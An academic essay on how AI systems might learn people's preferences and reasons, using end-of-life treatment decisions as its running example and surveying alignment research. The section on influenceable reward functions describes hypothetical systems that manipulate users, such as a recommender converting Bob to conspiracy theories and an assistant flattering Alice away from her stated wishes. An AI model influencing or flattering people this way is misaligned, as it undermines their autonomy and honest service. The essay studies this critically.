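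Knowing a person's reasons helps a program predict her choices. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that a ranking learned from past choices covers only the options in those choices. If the program has learned how she responds to the properties of options, it can combine those responses to predict what she would choose in a situation she has never faced, as is the case for most patients on a ventilator.

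A preference theorist can accept all this. On her account, a reason is just another property for the reward function to weigh, and a program will find the right weights if it sees enough varied choices. She is partly right, because reward functions can represent many reasons, and the problem with the twenty questions was the choice of questions. But better questions about treatments would still have two limits.

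Choices can't always reveal a person's reasons, because two reasons may apply to exactly the same options. Suppose Ana's church forbids exactly the treatments her late mother would have disapproved of. No choice of treatment could show whether she is obeying her church or her mother, so somebody would have to ask her. In the basic version of Dietrich and List's theory, two considerations that are true of exactly the same options count as one, though Dietrich and List say the theory could distinguish them by treating reasons as sentences.

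The other limit matters more for the endorsement test. Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that motivate a person from those that ought to, and allow that something may motivate her merely because she has noticed it. Suppose Ana's answers also show that she avoids anything involving a tube in her throat. A good program would accurately give tubes a negative weight. But she may wish her dread did not influence her, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict wishes his craving did not move him. The size of a weight measures how strongly a consideration moves her, but not whether she accepts it as a reason.

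### Mistakes and values

So far, the program's inputs have included what Ben believed the treatments would cost his family. Suppose the programmer instead enters what they would really have cost, which was nothing. Now c is 0 in all twenty questions, and on Ben's own function he should have accepted most of the time. Ana's function fits his answers much better, so the program infers that Ben objects to machines, when in fact he refused because he was mistaken about the cost.

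*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. The paper splits a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her errors and biases. Together they produce her behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The program observes π and has to recover R. But any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Ben might want nothing and have a planner that makes him refuse ventilators whatever he wants. Or he might long for a ventilator and have a planner that always picks what he wants least. Every explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged.

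When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and argue that this preference does not help here. An explanation that reverses the person's preferences and assumes they always act against them needs only a few more instructions than the original. The sensible explanation is probably longer than some absurd ones, because it must include how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. More observation doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete information about what the person would do in every situation. Swapping the cups can show whether someone chose by taste or colour, but no such test can distinguish a man who wants to die from one who wants to live and always acts against his wishes.

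People still understand each other, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we could not have learned these from behaviour alone. The nurse who corrects Ben makes several such assumptions, which nobody would want a hospital to do without. She assumes that he believes her, and that if he changes his answer, the earlier one was the mistake.

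Other cases are more contentious. Ana may want to obey God and be doing so, or she may want what most people want and be led astray by a false belief about God. Her behaviour fits both explanations equally well. An atheist programmer might put Ana's faith in the planner, along with Ben's mistake about the bills, while Ana's sister would put it in the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, so any split between planner and reward function reflects the judgements of whoever made it.

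It would also help here to apply the rule that doctors should correct only what a patient would want corrected. Under that rule, Ben's belief about the bills belongs in the planner, and Ana's faith belongs in the reward function. But the rule is itself a normative assumption, and a program can't apply it from choices alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favour assuming resource rationality, on which many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. A program built on this assumption can treat a hasty choice as weaker evidence than one made after long thought, and they suggest it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. This would suit a preference theorist who relies on informed preferences, and it rules out the man who always does the opposite of what he wants. But Ben may have thought about the bills for years, in which case the program would give great weight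 to a decision based on a mistake.

### When learning changes what people want

These methods treat a person's wants as fixed while the system learns them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models wants that can change, including as a result of the system's own actions. In this model, a person has a "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a separate reward function for each state she could be in. The designers then have to decide which of these functions to use to score the system's actions.

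Carroll and colleagues describe an invented user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, but once he believes, each further exposure scores +100. A system that maximises the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to this objective.

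Scoring everything by Bob's original wants would protect him, but the same approach fails other people. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that stuck to his initial standards would encourage those habits, even if he was about to question them. Derek, whose case is adapted from Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, and he succeeds but finds that he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because that is what he used to want.

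Asking people at the end whether they are satisfied is no safer. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up content but eating badly. According to Carroll and colleagues, training from human feedback has a similar objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, as one would expect if Carroll and colleagues are right.

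Having the system plan less far ahead removes some of its incentives to influence people, but not all of them. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the later loss of users' trust in the site. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. The most careful objective requires the system to do at least as well as no system by the standards of every state the person could reach. In Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies, because any other action would be worse than no system by the standards of either the Bob who hates conspiracy theories or the Bob who loves them.

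We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead. He hates the first lesson (−100) and loves all the later ones (+100 each). Most people would think better of this system, although the arithmetic is the same. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point by changing the story behind Bob's example.

Neither the person before the change nor the person after it has the authority to endorse it merely because of timing, but the two may disagree less about the system's reason than about the result. The system showed Bob conspiracy theories because a converted Bob would be easier to satisfy. The original Bob would reject that reason, and the converted Bob probably would too, since he thinks he believes the theories because they are true. Alice would have as little reason to accept "you were easier to please this way", before or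 after her change. Derek's case differs because, even as an unhappy poet, he might still agree that his ambition had been a good reason to encourage him at first, though not to continue once he hated the life.

This won't settle every case, because a converted Bob may be glad he changed, whatever caused it and for whatever reason. Christman's conditions help here, because Bob might have resisted the change if he had paid attention to how it was happening. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express people's wishes about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state to another. A preference theorist could adopt that extension and count a wish not to be manipulated among Bob's preferences. The program would still have to learn that wish, and Bob's clicks are poor evidence of it because the system is changing him as he clicks.

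### Extrapolating what people would want

One response to mistaken and malleable wants is to work out what people would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and it would extrapolate them in the way people would wish it to. In a simple case, a man asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the system, knowing that the diamond is in the other box, gives him the other box.

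Yudkowsky did not expect to find a ready-made reward function inside people, and in a message to a mailing list he denied that human beings maximise expected utility at all. He did not claim to have a finished theory. *Collective Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) predicts that it will be out of date within weeks, and a later note in it says this took two days.

Ben, who is wrong about the bills, is like the man with the boxes. Ana's case shows why the formula has several parts. She might lose her faith if she knew more, but she may wish above all to be a faithful person, and the formula doesn't specify which part should prevail. Carroll and colleagues class the proposal among objectives that privilege one reward function, and point out that somebody has to make a value judgement to choose that function. Sobel's and Rosati's objections to fully informed selves also apply here. *Coherent Extrapolated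 Volition*, an entry in LessWrong's old wiki, lists two main problems: nobody knows how to build the system, and human values may not converge.

A defender of the preference view can welcome the proposal as Harsanyi's idea on a larger scale, and can say it is unfair to demand a working design because the proposal describes what a system should aim at. As an aim, it has an advantage over learning from clicks, since it takes account of what people think of their own wants. But its result, like a statistical prediction, would not show the doctors Ana's reasons, and they would be even less able to check it.

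### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to aim at preferences at all. People construct preferences from reasons and from richer ideas such as honesty, beauty or health, and sometimes they fail to form a preference. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, yet not regard them as equal. A reward function gives each option a single number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie.

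Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, brings the values together as far as she can, and then decides. Ana might evaluate a ventilator by her faith, by comfort and by what it would mean for her sister, and let her faith settle the matter. Another patient might get stuck at the second step, and a program that modelled the steps could report this instead of inventing an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that choices may reveal too little about such values, and suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of the concepts.

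They also reject the preference theorist's suggestion that values are just properties with weights. The weights do not justify trading one value against another, and many values are not properties that a program can detect by inspecting an option. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act brings them closer to doing it.

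For these reasons, they would have designers align a system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to maximise its user's satisfaction. This approach fits decisions for patients well, because surrogates already have standards to follow. A hospital could require a program acting as a surrogate to look for the patient's own words before considering statistics, and never to rely on the cost to the ward.

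A preference theorist will answer that agreed standards are preferences too, held by the people who agreed on them. Suppose Jane thinks that only her religion bears on her treatment. If a committee approved predictions based on age, she could complain that its preferences had replaced hers. Her complaint seems right, and it shows that a standard can't replace knowledge of the individual. Any decent standard for surrogates would direct them to what the patient valued. But a standard can limit the grounds a system may use, including grounds the patient never considered.

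### Asking people what they attend to

The most direct way to learn people's reasons is to ask for them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about the weapons the rioters of 6 January carried. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when it answers.

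The interviews were designed to find the values behind slogans. If a participant said "abortion is murder", the interviewer might ask what good that rule protects, or about a time when the participant had lived by it. The interviewer looked for what people pay attention to when they choose, and it left out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second check reflects something she values. The interviewer wrote up the results as a "values card", a short list that the participant could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

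To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant three stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and asked whether the person had become wiser. Where most participants agreed, the researchers recorded a link between the two values. The resulting graph, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. After seeing which values others had judged wiser and less wise than their own, 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair.

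These figures are encouraging, but the interviewer may have influenced them. The same model questioned people, drafted their cards and wrote stories intended to make each change look like progress, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway participants. Researchers should therefore ask the participants again later, without the chatbot. Participants were also as likely to approve a card from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are vague enough to suit almost anything.

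The objection from the preference side is that a card records only what a person has said, and people misreport their motives. Park and colleagues' interviews did not help predict what people did with real money. Researchers could meet this objection by testing whether a patient's card helps predict her choices in cases the interview did not cover, such as the free ventilator. If it didn't, her doctors would have reason to doubt the card. But a patient may fail to live up to a value she sincerely holds, like the man on a diet who orders dessert, so a wrong prediction would not prove that the value was not hers.

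For decisions about one patient, her card is more useful than the graph. The graph is meant to guide a chatbot that serves everyone, and it promotes the values that most participants judged wiser. "Informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose towards the top as more people took part. Ranking values this way may be good for advising strangers, but Ana's doctors would have no reason to follow a majority that preferred some other value to her faith. Her card would also need to show how much each value matters to her relative to the others.

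An interview like this might have worked well for Ben. He would have begun with the bills, and the interviewer would have asked what good it would do to avoid them. His card would have read something like "whether my children will be spared hardship", with no mention of money, because the money was only a means. A program that applied the card to the true facts would not have refused the ventilator because of the bills. But nobody could have spotted his mistake from the card alone, so the hospital should keep the transcript of the interview too.
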